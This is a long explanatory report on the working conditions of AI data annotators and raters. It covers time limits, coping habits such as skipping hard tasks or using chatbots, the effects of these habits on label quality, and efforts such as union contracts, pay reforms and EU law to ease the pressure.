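Suggestions also make agreement less useful as a check. Two annotators who accept the same wrong box will agree, even if neither would have drawn it unaided. A firm can test for this by giving a small share of items to annotators without suggestions and comparing the labels. Checking one photograph in 20 this way would add about 70 hours to the batch. If suggestions cut labeling time by 23 percent, the firm would still save about 250 hours overall.

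### When disagreement is information

A disagreement over a label is worth investigating before anyone records it as an error. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of disagreement that call for different remedies. The examples here are from street scenes and chatbot ratings.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator misses a cyclist in plain view | Feedback or retraining |
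| Ambiguity | The rules don't mention posters | Clearer instructions |
| Impossibility | A figure is too blurred to identify | A better image, or removing the item |
| Subjectivity | Raters value brevity differently | Clearer criteria or different classes |
| Identity | An AI system answers a question about human preferences | Different annotators |

Retraining helps only when disagreement comes from annotators' errors. Harvey and colleagues cite a study that found managers often treated every item with low agreement as an annotator's error. Some refused to pay large numbers of annotators when the widespread disagreement was more likely due to unclear instructions or unusable data, which would have caused the next group of annotators the same trouble.

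A firm can often tell careless mistakes from different readings of a rule by giving annotators some of the same items again a few weeks later. If two people disagree but each repeats their earlier answer, they probably understand the rule differently. If their own answers change, they are more likely guessing or making slips. Repeating 1 percent of the photographs would add only 14 hours to the batch. Yet Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported such a test.

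Forcing agreement can lose information a project needs. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses constantly interrupted each other, and the annotators could not agree whether to label a remark about a woman's sexual behaviour once or three times. The team switched to labelling longer passages, expecting more agreement. Repeated remarks within a passage then counted only once, although a jury may be more influenced by hearing a remark five times than once.

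Clients eventually need a single answer when labels are used to train a car to brake, but they may do better to keep the split when raters compare chatbot answers. If seven raters prefer one answer and four prefer the other, recording 64 percent gives engineers more information than recording "better", and it takes no extra annotation time because the votes already exist. James recommends reporting the distribution of labels as well as the level of agreement between annotators, especially in subjective work.

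In salaried image work, there are usually only two opinions to preserve, the annotator's and the checker's. The companies in *Quality Assured* delivered only the corrected version, and Data Futures recorded the original label in its error log under the annotator's name. If the firm delivered both versions, the client could see which photographs two trained people had labeled differently and whether the same rule kept causing disagreements.

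## How do annotators cope, and what does coping cost?

At Data Futures, every label a reviewer changed counted against an individual annotator, and an hourly tracker recorded how fast that annotator worked. Annotators have little say in either measure, so they adapt how they work. Some of their methods improve the labels and speed up the work. Others protect their results on these measures by leaving difficult items unlabelled, or rely on unpaid hours.

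Surveys have measured only a few of these habits, mainly skipping tasks and using chatbots. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews, from what Chandhiramowuli saw at one company, and from people writing about their own jobs. In the research project Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in countries including Venezuela, Kenya and Syria studied their own workplaces and presented the results as comics, films and reports. Accounts like these can explain why someone adopted a habit, but the contributors each chose their own questions, so their answers can't be combined to show how common a habit is.

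### Shortcuts and a look through the folder

The annotator who spent two weeks working out his software's keyboard shortcuts did it alone because his company's orientation training didn't cover them. He told Wang and colleagues about it with pride. If picking a class from a menu with the mouse takes two seconds and pressing a key takes half a second, the shortcuts save 24 seconds on a photograph with 16 boxes, about a third of the 71 seconds available under the seven-day deadline. The annotator can spend that time searching the background for small figures, which may well improve the labels.

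A printed list of shortcuts would have given every newcomer the same advantage on the first day. Annotators could write one themselves, but if the whole team speeds up, the firm may raise everyone's target. That gave them a reason to keep shortcuts secret, though none of the annotators in the study described doing so.

Another annotator always looked through the whole folder before starting. At two seconds per photograph, this takes a little over eight minutes for a day's 250 photographs. If each correction takes 92 seconds, the scan saves time once it prevents six of them. It probably also makes the labels more consistent, because the annotator has seen the odd cases before deciding how to treat the first one. He was sure it reduced his mistakes, though nobody measured by how much.

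### Asking a neighbour

Annotators at Data Futures often tilted their monitors towards the next desk to ask for a second opinion. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues heard them ask whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back, whether a bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper, and whether two products matched if their colours had different names. The video was often blurred and the products unfamiliar in India, so a colleague who recognised the bottle could save several minutes of searching.

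One case on the project for cashierless shops needed three or four annotators. An adult had entered a shop with three children, who raced between the aisles picking up items, many of which the adult put back. The annotators had to check whether the automatic bill was right. Each followed one child through the video, and then they decided together what the family had left with.

The centre's system credited each task to one person. If four people had each spent ten minutes on the bill, the records would have shown one ten-minute task and no output from the other three people for that time. The client could not have known from this that such a bill takes 40 minutes of work. Helping teammates did count towards the goodwill part of the performance score, but a manager's impression of someone's helpfulness does little to make up for a low hourly count.

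Help from colleagues probably makes individual labels more accurate, but it makes agreement between annotators a weaker check on accuracy. Two neighbours who have discussed how to label a bottle will give it the same label, whether or not they are right. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed had to settle on an answer in a consensus meeting. One of them said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. Varsha Bansal reported her account in a Guardian article, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces on his site in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). In the article, Casilli also warns that people with more education or motivation may sway a group's decision.

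Annotators also help each other through private chats. Most companies in the study by Wang and colleagues banned personal messaging programs for work, yet annotators commonly set up WhatsApp groups. One group included senior staff, whom a new annotator described as "very sweet" and quick to help. A group can answer in minutes a question that would take a day to get answered by the client. But only people in the group see the answer. If two groups make different decisions about whether to draw boxes around reflections, the client gets a batch labelled under two rules, with no record of either. Companies have a fair reason for the ban, since they lose control of a client's image once someone posts a screenshot of it from a private phone.

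Annotators on the cashierless shops project could also help each other rest by swapping days off, if a manager approved. They had six days off a month, one in some weeks and two in others, and not always at weekends. Swapping was safer than taking unplanned leave, which could lower their goodwill score.

### Skipping the hard ones

Teju, an annotator at Data Futures, once had to decide whether two products in online shops were the same, but couldn't tell whether the first was a film or a video game. Her colleagues took turns reading the description, but none was sure either. One of them, Ram, advised her to skip it: "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!"

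Ram's advice made sense for Teju. A wrong answer would lower her accuracy rate, and spending more time on the product would lower her hourly count. Clicking "Skip Task" avoided both. Several annotators told Wang and colleagues that they preferred "easy tasks", which also help to keep the hourly count up.

Skipping harms the data because annotators don't skip at random. Suppose 5,000 of the client's 50,000 photographs are hard. Annotators label 99 percent of the easy photographs correctly and 80 percent of the hard ones. The table shows what happens if they skip 40 percent of the hard photographs and nobody else labels them.

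| | Nobody skips | Annotators skip 40% of the hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy photographs labelled | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Hard photographs labelled | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 97.1% | 97.8% |

The share of correct labels rises although no one's labelling has improved. A client who looks only at that figure would be pleased, but its model has 2,000 fewer crowded crossings to learn from.

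If engineers also test the model on this batch, they will overestimate its accuracy. A model that is right on 99 percent of easy photographs and 70 percent of hard ones would score 96.1 percent on the full batch, but 97.2 percent on the batch with the gaps. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that a client could have learned most from the ambiguous tasks about the world its system has to handle.

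In a survey of American raters by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than 60 percent said they skipped or escalated tasks at least once in a while because the AET was too short, and 33 percent did so frequently every week. These percentages seem to refer to the roughly 110 respondents who had AETs, so the frequent group would be about 36 people. The survey counted skipping and escalating together, but an escalated task may reach somebody with more time or knowledge, while a skipped one may never get a label.

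A skip can still be more useful to the client than a guess. If the tool records the annotator's reason and keeps the item, the client gets a list of the photographs its rules don't cover. Skipping does harm when the button discards the item and the scoring penalizes honest attempts.

### Google's limit on skipping

Until December 2024, Google told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. It then told them that they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarises guidelines that TechCrunch obtained. Raters instead had to judge only the parts of an answer they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the knowledge. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained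 harmful content that required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping a task was supposed "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". A Google spokesperson replied that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood, such as the formatting. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) accepts that technical accuracy is not all that matters in an answer, but says the change looks like lower standards in exchange for more data.

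When raters skip specialised answers and nobody more qualified takes over, Google gets no ratings for the answers where a mistake may do the most harm. When raters can't skip, Google gets a rating for every answer, but a high rating may mean only that the answer was well laid out. The notes could solve this problem if engineers treated ratings with notes separately, but Google has not said whether they do.

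The new rule also removed one way of coping with the timer. A rater on the American west coast told the Guardian that he gets several questions a day he isn't qualified to handle. He had recently had to check the accuracy of one answer on astrophysics and another on mathematics, and said he knew nothing about either subject. He can no longer pass such questions on, so he has to look things up quickly or guess.

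### Longer days and unpaid preparation

Some annotators meet the target by working longer. One told Wang and colleagues that her shift officially ran from nine to six, but it took her ten or eleven hours to deliver a project early. Annotators in that study typically spent eight to ten hours a day on tasks, and sometimes twelve. These figures exclude other time at the office, so their workdays were probably longer.

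Working two extra hours improves the labels if the annotator is still alert. With 250 photographs to finish, a seven-hour day allows 101 seconds for each and a nine-hour day allows 130. But an annotator on a fixed salary who works eleven hours instead of nine earns 18 percent less per hour, and labels the last photographs after working since morning. Meeting the target this way also makes it look reasonable, as the unrecorded hours did at Sama.

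On platforms, people often do extra work before the timer starts. The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025) is a first-person account by an editor who wrote questions about images and the ideal answers to them. A task with several linked questions had a three-hour limit, which included the time spent finding an image detailed enough to support them all. The limit was tight, so some workers began looking for images before they started the timer, without pay.

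The platform later cut the time it paid at the full rate and added a second period at a lower rate. The author's pay eventually fell from $40 an hour to $25 an hour for a set number of minutes and about $14 an hour after that. Suppose the author spends half an hour finding the image, then works for an hour at the full rate and half an hour at the lower rate. The author would earn about $32 for two hours' work, or $16 an hour, while the platform would record a task of 90 minutes. The time that Chris, the television writer, spent reading instructions with Mercor's timer switched off also went unrecorded.

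AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports a 2022 study in which platform workers in the Global South worked an average of 22.7 hours a week and were unpaid for 7.8 of them, about 34 percent. At that rate, a platform wage of $3 an hour comes to just under $2 per hour worked. Some of the unpaid hours may not be a response to time pressure, since workers on such platforms also train themselves in their own time.

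Other annotators stay available at night. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said that she and other workers left their computers on and started at three in the morning when well-paid tasks appeared. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a scene from Dzieza's reporting on professionals who train AI, in which managers announced new work at seven in the evening without saying how long it would last. One worker asked in the chat "whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answered, so the workers exchanged tips on staying awake. Staying up secures their income, but tired annotators are worse at judging difficult answers.

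### Moving the mouse while reading

Salomons, the former government manager who took up AI training, had to install software that tracked his time and scored his productivity. He didn't mind the time tracking, because he thought people would cheat if they reported their own hours, but he did mind the productivity score. As he understood it, the program counted mouse movement as work, and a score below 65 percent could put him on a list of people with restricted access to tasks.

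Much of Salomons's job was reading long passages and watching videos for small details, which he did sitting still. If the program scored the share of minutes in which the mouse moved, someone who read without touching it for four minutes in every ten would score 60 percent and be in trouble. So Salomons got into the habit of slowly moving the mouse as he read, and of moving it again after every sentence he typed.

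This distracted him somewhat and gave the platform no information about his work. Eventually he stopped taking tasks with reading or video, because they would hurt his score however well he did them. If others did the same, those tasks would go to people who moved the mouse a lot or read very little. This is one man's account, and partly his guess at how the software worked. But Chris and Salomons were dealing with the same fault in two kinds of program, one by giving up pay and the other by faking activity.

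### Asking a chatbot

A rater who has five minutes to check ten facts can paste the whole answer into a chatbot and get a verdict in seconds. Andrew Lauzon, the senior rater who was told to ask Gemini, said managers at GlobalLogic recommended this. He thought they wanted as many ratings as possible and didn't want anyone spending an hour on research. On most other projects, people who use a chatbot don't tell the client.

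Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had paid online workers to write free text, and 44 of those had noticed chatbot-written answers. The share was 60 percent among researchers with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have missed such answers.

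The 44 percent is the share of researchers who encountered at least one suspicious answer. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier studies on the share of workers who use chatbots. One, from 2023, estimated that 30 to 40 percent of online workers relied on chatbots to produce text. In the other, from 2025, 34 percent of participants on the platform Prolific said they used one for open-ended questions. The second figure may be too low because some people won't admit to it. Both studies concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Nobody has a comparable figure for salaried annotators who draw boxes, and they would gain much less from a chatbot.

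Using a chatbot saves the annotator time, but the client loses the independent human judgement it paid for, and could have bought the chatbot's answer directly for far less. Chatbot text also tends to be more uniform than text written by people, and 24 of the 127 researchers who described the effects on their data mentioned this.

The damage is easiest to calculate for majority votes. As in the earlier example, three independent annotators who are each right 80 percent of the time reach 89.6 percent together. If all three copy a chatbot that is also right 80 percent of the time, they agree on every item, but the majority is right only 80 percent of the time. If 34 percent of annotators used the same chatbot, a random group of three would include at least two of them 27 percent of the time. Those two matching votes would decide the label whatever the third annotator chose, even though the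 client had paid for three judgments.

Clients can't reliably tell which workers have used a chatbot. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot answers, 28 relied on a writing style that seemed artificial, 28 on unusually fast completion, and five on automatic detectors. Any of these methods can wrongly flag a worker. Seventeen of the researchers rejected submissions and seven withheld payment, so some honest workers have probably lost money for writing fluently or working fast. Six researchers kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

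The writing style of a label such as "van" can't show whether a chatbot produced it. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring workers on the information their answers contain beyond what a chatbot could have supplied. This would reward annotators for noticing things a chatbot misses, which is the reason for hiring people. The researchers tested the method's assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models.

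Some use of chatbots is harmless. A worker who has to find a fact and check it against a reliable page may do so faster with one, and researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues said that acceptable use depends on the task. Better-paid people are also tempted to use chatbots. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey, which was about chatbot use, but Velutharambath and colleagues had not forbidden them to do so.

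### Anxiety, exhaustion and suspension

When these methods aren't enough, the pressure can make people ill. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas who rates Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, told the Guardian that she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. She said the pressure gave her anxiety and panic attacks, and that her employer offered no mental health support. The time limit may not be the only cause, because she also had to review violent and sexual material that nobody had prepared her for.

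The annotator who wrote for The Spinoff described similar symptoms, though the tasks were mostly harmless. The annotator sometimes submitted work with less than a minute left, sweating and with a racing heart. Letting a task time out could mean losing hours of pay, even if the platform had failed, but rushing could lead to a bad score from reviewers. A team lead eventually said that the annotator's quality was high but that the company disapproved of the speed, because annotators were not supposed to use all the time available. The annotator never found out how much time would have been acceptable.

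Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024, also found that careful work counted against her. The company first told her to put quality before quantity and not to worry about time. Within days, team leads were asking why she had spent an hour on one task, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

These are individual accounts, and no survey has established how many annotators become ill because of targets. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked mainly about the support available. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer provided no mental health services, and only 23 percent had health insurance through their employer. A rater who told the researchers about the AET had watched colleagues burn out after trying to beat it, which suggests that working harder is a risky way to cope when nobody knows what speed is required.

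Suspension can end an annotator's income. In the American survey, suspensions were common and usually unpaid. In the interviews, a former Outlier worker described logging in one day in February to find that the platform had suspended the account for breaking its community guidelines. The support team's reply read like an automatic template. Three months later, a friendly manager got the account restored, and the worker concluded that software had flagged it and no person had reviewed the case.

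Pawloski never learned why Mechanical Turk had suspended her either. Platforms say they keep the reasons secret so that scammers can't learn how to avoid detection. That is a real concern, but honest workers who don't know which habit caused a suspension can't correct it. They also have good reason to avoid anything unusual, including the slow, difficult tasks that clients most need help with.

### Why annotators leave

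Many annotators don't stay long enough to become very experienced. Managers of annotation firms told Wang and colleagues that people typically leave after 12 to 18 months. In the American survey, the median time with the current employer was one year, and only 21 percent of respondents had been there for more than three years. Those respondents were still in their jobs and their full stays will be longer, so the two figures are less similar than they look.

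Besides pressure, annotators were frustrated by their pay and job insecurity. One Indian annotator's greatest frustration was that no employer had given her a yearly rise, so her pay went up only when she was promoted. Of the 25 annotators interviewed, 22 had been promoted once, but only two had risen above senior checker. Another annotator no longer wanted to work in the field because companies hire many people for a project and dismiss them when it ends. About a third of the group had lost a job during the pandemic, and five of them were still looking for work when interviewed.

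Good working conditions can keep annotators in the job. One manager in the study worked for a company that employed its own annotators in the United States. They had been there for more than three years, while the annotators it hired through outside firms kept changing. The in-house annotators may have had better pay as well as steadier work, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more, but it suggests that high turnover isn't inevitable in annotation.

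Turnover costs the firm money and harms the data. In a team of 20 where people stay for 15 months on average, 16 leave each year. If each replacement needs two weeks' training, the firm pays for 32 weeks of work a year that produces no labels. The team also loses the shortcuts and the unwritten answers about gravel and reflections that the leavers knew. Someone who becomes a checker after the usual six months perhaps stays another six to twelve, so checkers may be nearly as new as the annotators whose labels they correct.

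The Spinoff's author stayed on the platform for 18 months, then quit late one night during another unpaid training session, unable even to read the instructions. Quitting was a relief, but the lost income still makes some weeks difficult. Many people the author met there needed the money too much to leave.

### Annotators who like the work

Most of the Indian annotators were fairly positive about annotation despite their complaints. Several were proud that machine learning depends on people like them. One said the work had to be exact because wrong labels would lead to a faulty car. This pride benefits the client, because an annotator who thinks about the car has a reason to look twice at a figure by the kerb, even when the target doesn't reward the extra care.

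Raters have also enjoyed seeing a model improve. A woman who joined GlobalLogic early in 2024 liked learning how AI systems work and helping to make Gemini's answers sound more human. She began to doubt the quality of her ratings only when her time for each task was halved. Another GlobalLogic worker enjoyed becoming skilled at judging accuracy and tone, until the company, without warning, began giving her different tasks every day.

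Many annotators value flexibility. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) reports a survey of American annotators in which 94 percent said income had attracted them to the work and 91 percent said flexibility had. Nearly three in four hoped to use the skills in later jobs in AI or technology. Scale AI, which depends on such workers, hosts the report on its website, and the questions about motives provide little information about time limits. Still, the result is believable, because respondents to the union's survey also valued remote work and flexible hours.

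The two surveys seem to have reached people in different situations. In the Oxford Economics survey, 94 percent of respondents had other professional or academic activities, while 45 percent of the union's respondents had no other job. People who annotate for extra money in the evenings can log off when the tasks become unreasonable, but those who need the work to pay the rent have to accept the timer, or skip tasks, rush and work unpaid to get round it.

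Some annotators would otherwise have no job at all. Thirty-four percent of respondents to the union's survey had a disability, and several interviewees said that illness or caring for relatives ruled out a conventional workplace. One contractor moved to online work after catching Covid three times in a campus job. A Telus worker in Pennsylvania rates content while her daughter plays or naps, because she can't afford childcare. Yet only three of the 42 respondents with a disability who answered a question about adjustments to their working conditions had any. An adjustment might, for example, give a slower reader more time.

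## What has been tried to ease the pressure, and does it work?

Extra time helps an individual annotator who reads slowly, but most proposals would change the terms for a whole team. Contact with the client's engineers addresses unclear rules, pay for training and rework addresses unpaid hours, and a union contract can limit monitoring and sudden dismissals. Researchers have tested better-written instructions but hardly any of the other measures.

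### Direct contact with the people who set the task

Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, followed two groups of annotators who worked for IBM researchers between May 2024 and May 2025. Seven internal IBM annotators could reach the researchers by instant message or video call. Forty external annotators worked through an annotation company. The researchers met weekly with the company's representative, who received their feedback in batches and decided how to pass it on.

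Both groups wrote conversations meant to be hard for a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. At each turn, the annotator asked a question, read the passages the chatbot had found, searched for better ones and corrected its answer. After a pilot, the researchers told both groups that their conversations were too easy.

| Average per conversation | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, main task | Internal, main task |
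|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The groups started out much alike, and both improved, but the internal group improved far more. Longer conversations explain part of the gap, but the internal annotators also corrected a larger share of the chatbot's answers, 92 percent compared with the external annotators' 71 percent. In a final review, 87 percent of the internal group's conversations passed, compared with 69 percent of the external group's. Before that review, the annotation company had rejected 309 of the 800 conversations its annotators had written.

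Rosenthal and colleagues credit the closer contact, but the internal annotators also earned an hourly wage, while the external ones were paid only for each accepted conversation and so had a reason to stop after four turns. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' experience, whereas most of the external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. The internal group also did most of the reviewing, including of its own conversations. The researchers acknowledge that this was not a controlled study. It is good evidence for direct contact, hourly pay and experience combined, but we can't tell from it how much the contact contributed.

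Contact didn't reduce the work either. Internal annotators took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation, while external ones took 30 to 45. One internal annotator complained of "way too much reading and re-reading". The internal annotators had learned from feedback to do more for each item, which an annotator with a fixed time limit can't do.

The internal annotators had already asked about many of the faults found in the external group's conversations, so the researchers used those questions to improve the guidelines and training videos for everyone. A client could copy this part of the arrangement cheaply by having its engineers talk to a few of an outsourcing firm's annotators during the first week, then sending the answers to the whole team.

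### Paying for all the hours

A rule about reflections doesn't help annotators who aren't paid for all their time. AlgorithmWatch interviewed John, a British worker who started at $15 an hour, a few cents above the minimum wage at the time. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he effectively earned $11.25 an hour. Paying him for the training would have added $180 to the $540 the company paid for his work.

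The cost to a client depends on how long the project takes. Labelling the batch of 50,000 photographs takes 1,400 hours, which costs $21,000 in wages at $15 an hour.

| Measure | Cause of pressure | Extra paid hours | Extra wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for correcting one photograph in ten | Unpaid rework | 140 | $2,100 |
| Pay 20 annotators for three days' training | Unpaid preparation | 420 | $6,300 |
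| Pay for three hours' waiting per 29 hours' work | Unpaid availability | 145 | About $2,200 |
| Judge the target over a week | Uneven difficulty | 0 | $0 |

Training is expensive here because the batch takes only ten days. On a project that lasts a year, the same three days would add just over 1 percent to the wage bill. Salaried annotators are already paid while they correct their work, so the equivalent reform for them is to count rework towards the daily target.

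These payments would raise annotators' effective pay. They might also improve the labels, but nobody has compared similar teams with and without them.

Switching from piece rates to hourly pay moves the cost of slow work from the annotator to the employer or client. In the IBM study, the internal annotators, who were paid by the hour, took about 80 percent longer over each conversation than the external annotators, who were paid by the piece. But the external group had much more of its work rejected. If we take the middle of the reported times and count both rounds of review, the external group spent nearly an hour and a half on each accepted conversation, while the internal group spent less than an hour and 20 minutes. The comparison is rough because the annotators estimated their own times and the internal group decided what to accept. Still, it suggests that piecework can look cheap mainly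 because annotators bear the cost of rejected items.

Competition makes these reforms hard for any one firm to adopt. Suppose two firms bid for the batch. The first pays for training and rework and needs $29,400 for wages, while the second pays for neither and needs $21,000. A client who compares only prices will choose the second firm, whose annotators will do the extra hours unpaid. Margins in routine labelling are too thin for the first firm to cover the difference. The client could solve this by requiring every bidder to pay for training and rework and asking each to list those hours separately. The client would then bear the cost, but would also see which firm had planned to skip training.

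### Counting over a week

A weekly target costs nothing in wages, and annotators miss it by chance less often than an hourly one. In the earlier batch, one photograph in ten is hard and the average is 43 an hour. If the firm sets a target of 41 an hour, even an annotator who works at a perfectly steady pace will miss it in about four hours out of ten, because hard photographs don't arrive evenly. If the firm averages the count over a seven-hour day, the same annotator misses the target about one day in six. Over a 35-hour week, the figure is about one week in 50.

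The firm can keep the hourly tracker as an early warning, as long as team leads stop making lunch depend on it. Measuring output over a longer period doesn't help if the target is too high. At 50 photographs an hour, the same annotator would need 70 minutes for each hour's work and would miss the target every week. Some Indian firms already set daily targets, but neither of the Indian studies tested whether a longer period reduced stress or errors.

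### What Google's raters won in 2023

Raters have had some success in bargaining over pay. Raters at Appen began a public campaign for higher wages and benefits in 2022, with help from the Alphabet Workers Union. NPR reported that they got their first raise in January 2023, to between $14 and $14.50 an hour. They had been earning roughly $10 to $13. The next month, about 50 Google workers rallied at Google's headquarters, and raters delivered a petition that more than 850 of them eventually signed. Appen then promised $15 an hour by the end of the year and raised the limit on weekly hours from 26 to 29. A rater working the maximum hours could now earn $406 a week at $14 an hour, up from $260 at $10.

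Appen did not answer NPR's questions, so its reasons are unknown, but the timing suggests that the campaign helped. The new limit of 29 hours a week also kept raters one hour below the level at which Google's supplier standards require health care and sick leave. The raise did not address the time limits on tasks.

### The Accenture contract

A contract signed in December 2024 covers about 25 people at the outsourcing firm Accenture who write and edit Google's help pages. They are not annotators, but Alba and Eidelson (2023) report in *‘Incredibly suspicious’* that the team's work had included improving answers from Google's search engine and chatbot. According to Alphabet Workers Union's *Google Help Workers Ratify Collective Contract With Accenture* (2024), the contract bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. It also guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs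 and six weeks' severance pay.

Under the union deal's ban on keystroke monitoring, Salomons would not have needed to keep moving the mouse while he read. Other terms of the deal give workers a way to complain about bad tools. Managers must meet with them every quarter to discuss tools and working conditions, and Bloomberg Law's *Google Contractors Reach Union Deal Banning Keystroke Monitoring* (2024) describes a committee in which management must consider workers' views on software.

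The contract terms the union highlights don't include a limit on workload or a minimum time per task. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer on the team, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity in 2025 that writers seemed to spend a quarter of their day answering the client's complaints about errors. The client wanted proof that its AI tool had introduced the errors, but the writers had to fix them either way. The contract expires on January 1, 2027.

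Accenture can turn off its own tracking software, but it can't promise more time when Google sets the deadline, so the union has tried to bring Google into the negotiations. On April 8, 2026, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces American labour law, ruled that Google was a joint employer of the Accenture workers and ordered it to bargain. Smith (2026) reports in *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling* that the company will challenge the decision. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2026) sent the dispute to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

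The outcome matters to raters too. The union's page *Google Help Content Creation Team* quotes an earlier ruling in which the board found that Google directly controlled the Accenture workers' hours, supervision and direction. Raters who follow a client's guidelines and time limits could make a similar argument, but each group would have to prove its own case.

### Dismissals at GlobalLogic

Raters at GlobalLogic tried to organise, and several lost their jobs. On January 21, 2025, Ricardo Levario and other union members used the company's social channels to send about 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and working conditions. According to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours two weeks later. Levario complained to the parent company, Hitachi, and lost his job soon afterwards.

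The union says GlobalLogic silenced and dismissed Levario for bringing up pay. Levario said the company told him he had broken its policy on social channels, as Eidelson (2025) reports in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*. In a recording that the union shared, a manager encouraged raters to post jokes but said talk of money and days off was "more of a one-on-one thing". American law generally protects talk about pay and days off if employees may discuss subjects unrelated to work.

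Michael Bailey, another rater, said in a work discussion that it would be nice to have his laid-off colleagues back to help with a growing workload. A leader replied that nobody was restricting his right to speak, but there was a time and place for it. GlobalLogic later held a disciplinary meeting with him, then fired him after he shared his recording of it in a private union chat. The company also fired a worker who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might affect their right to join the union.

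GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, so its side is known mainly from what its managers told workers. Google said Hitachi was the employer and was responsible for employment conditions. The NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), a public case record, still listed the first charge as open in December 2025.

The dispute may even have made accurate work harder. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic told workers not to ask each other too many questions, while still expecting 97 percent accuracy. Raters who can't check a doubtful case with a colleague have to spend longer on it or guess.

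In August 2025 GlobalLogic and its subcontractors laid off more than 200 raters. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that many of them linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay and conditions. Andrew Lauzon, the senior rater and union member, said he was told the reason was a "ramp-down on the project". A shrinking project could explain the cuts without any retaliation, and the reports don't show whether union members were more likely than other raters to lose their jobs.

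### Organising in Kenya and elsewhere

Fraizer describes a similar, earlier case in Kenya, where contractors lost their jobs when they tried to organise. They had labelled violent text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour and had also reviewed content for Meta. A lawsuit against Meta was still under way in May 2025.

Content moderators have since begun to organise across borders, which makes it harder for a client to pit one country's workers against another's. On April 30, 2025, they launched an alliance of trade unions from nine countries, not including the United States. The alliance and the labour federation UNI Global Union then published eight protocols for safe content moderation. The protocols are demands rather than agreements with employers, and they focus on moderators, although many of the same outsourcing firms also sell annotation.

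### Standards and European law

Fairwork scores companies on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It puts pressure on companies by publishing the scores, which clients can use to choose a supplier. Sama's revised overtime policy suggests this can work to some extent, but Fairwork did not measure whether the change made workers less tired or more accurate.

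Other groups, including Partnership on AI and TechEquity, have published standards for clients. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that no major technology company has put these recommendations into practice. The two organisations are not neutral judges, since TechEquity wrote one of the standards, but they are right that a client that follows a voluntary standard pays more than a competitor that ignores it.

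A law can bind all platforms within its jurisdiction. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until December 2, 2026 to put its rules into national law. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, national law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human, not software, must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. Platforms also may not use automated monitoring in a way that puts undue pressure on their employees.

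These rules address several of the problems raters describe, such as unexplained suspensions. But they don't set a minimum time per task, and the ban on undue pressure doesn't cover people who remain self-employed. The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it protects someone who labels street scenes in Lisbon but not someone who does the same task in Yaoundé.

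Salaried employees of outsourcing firms will probably gain less. The directive defines a platform as a business that provides a service online at a customer's request, organises people's paid work, and uses automated systems to monitor or make decisions about them. A centre where a team lead hands out files is unlikely to fit that definition, and its annotators are already employees. A centre where software assigns and times every task might fit, but courts would have to decide. The deadline for the new laws has only just passed, so it is too early to know whether they have changed any time limits.

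### Would better terms send the work elsewhere?

The main objection to all these measures is that clients can respond to higher prices by moving the work or automating it. Moving it is clearly possible. During the 2023 union drive at Accenture, the company told staff it would cut the Google Help team from about 130 people to 40. Tahlia Kirk said managers had told staff to train replacements in India and the Philippines. Accenture said it made the decision before hearing of any union activity, and Google said the only purpose was savings and efficiency.

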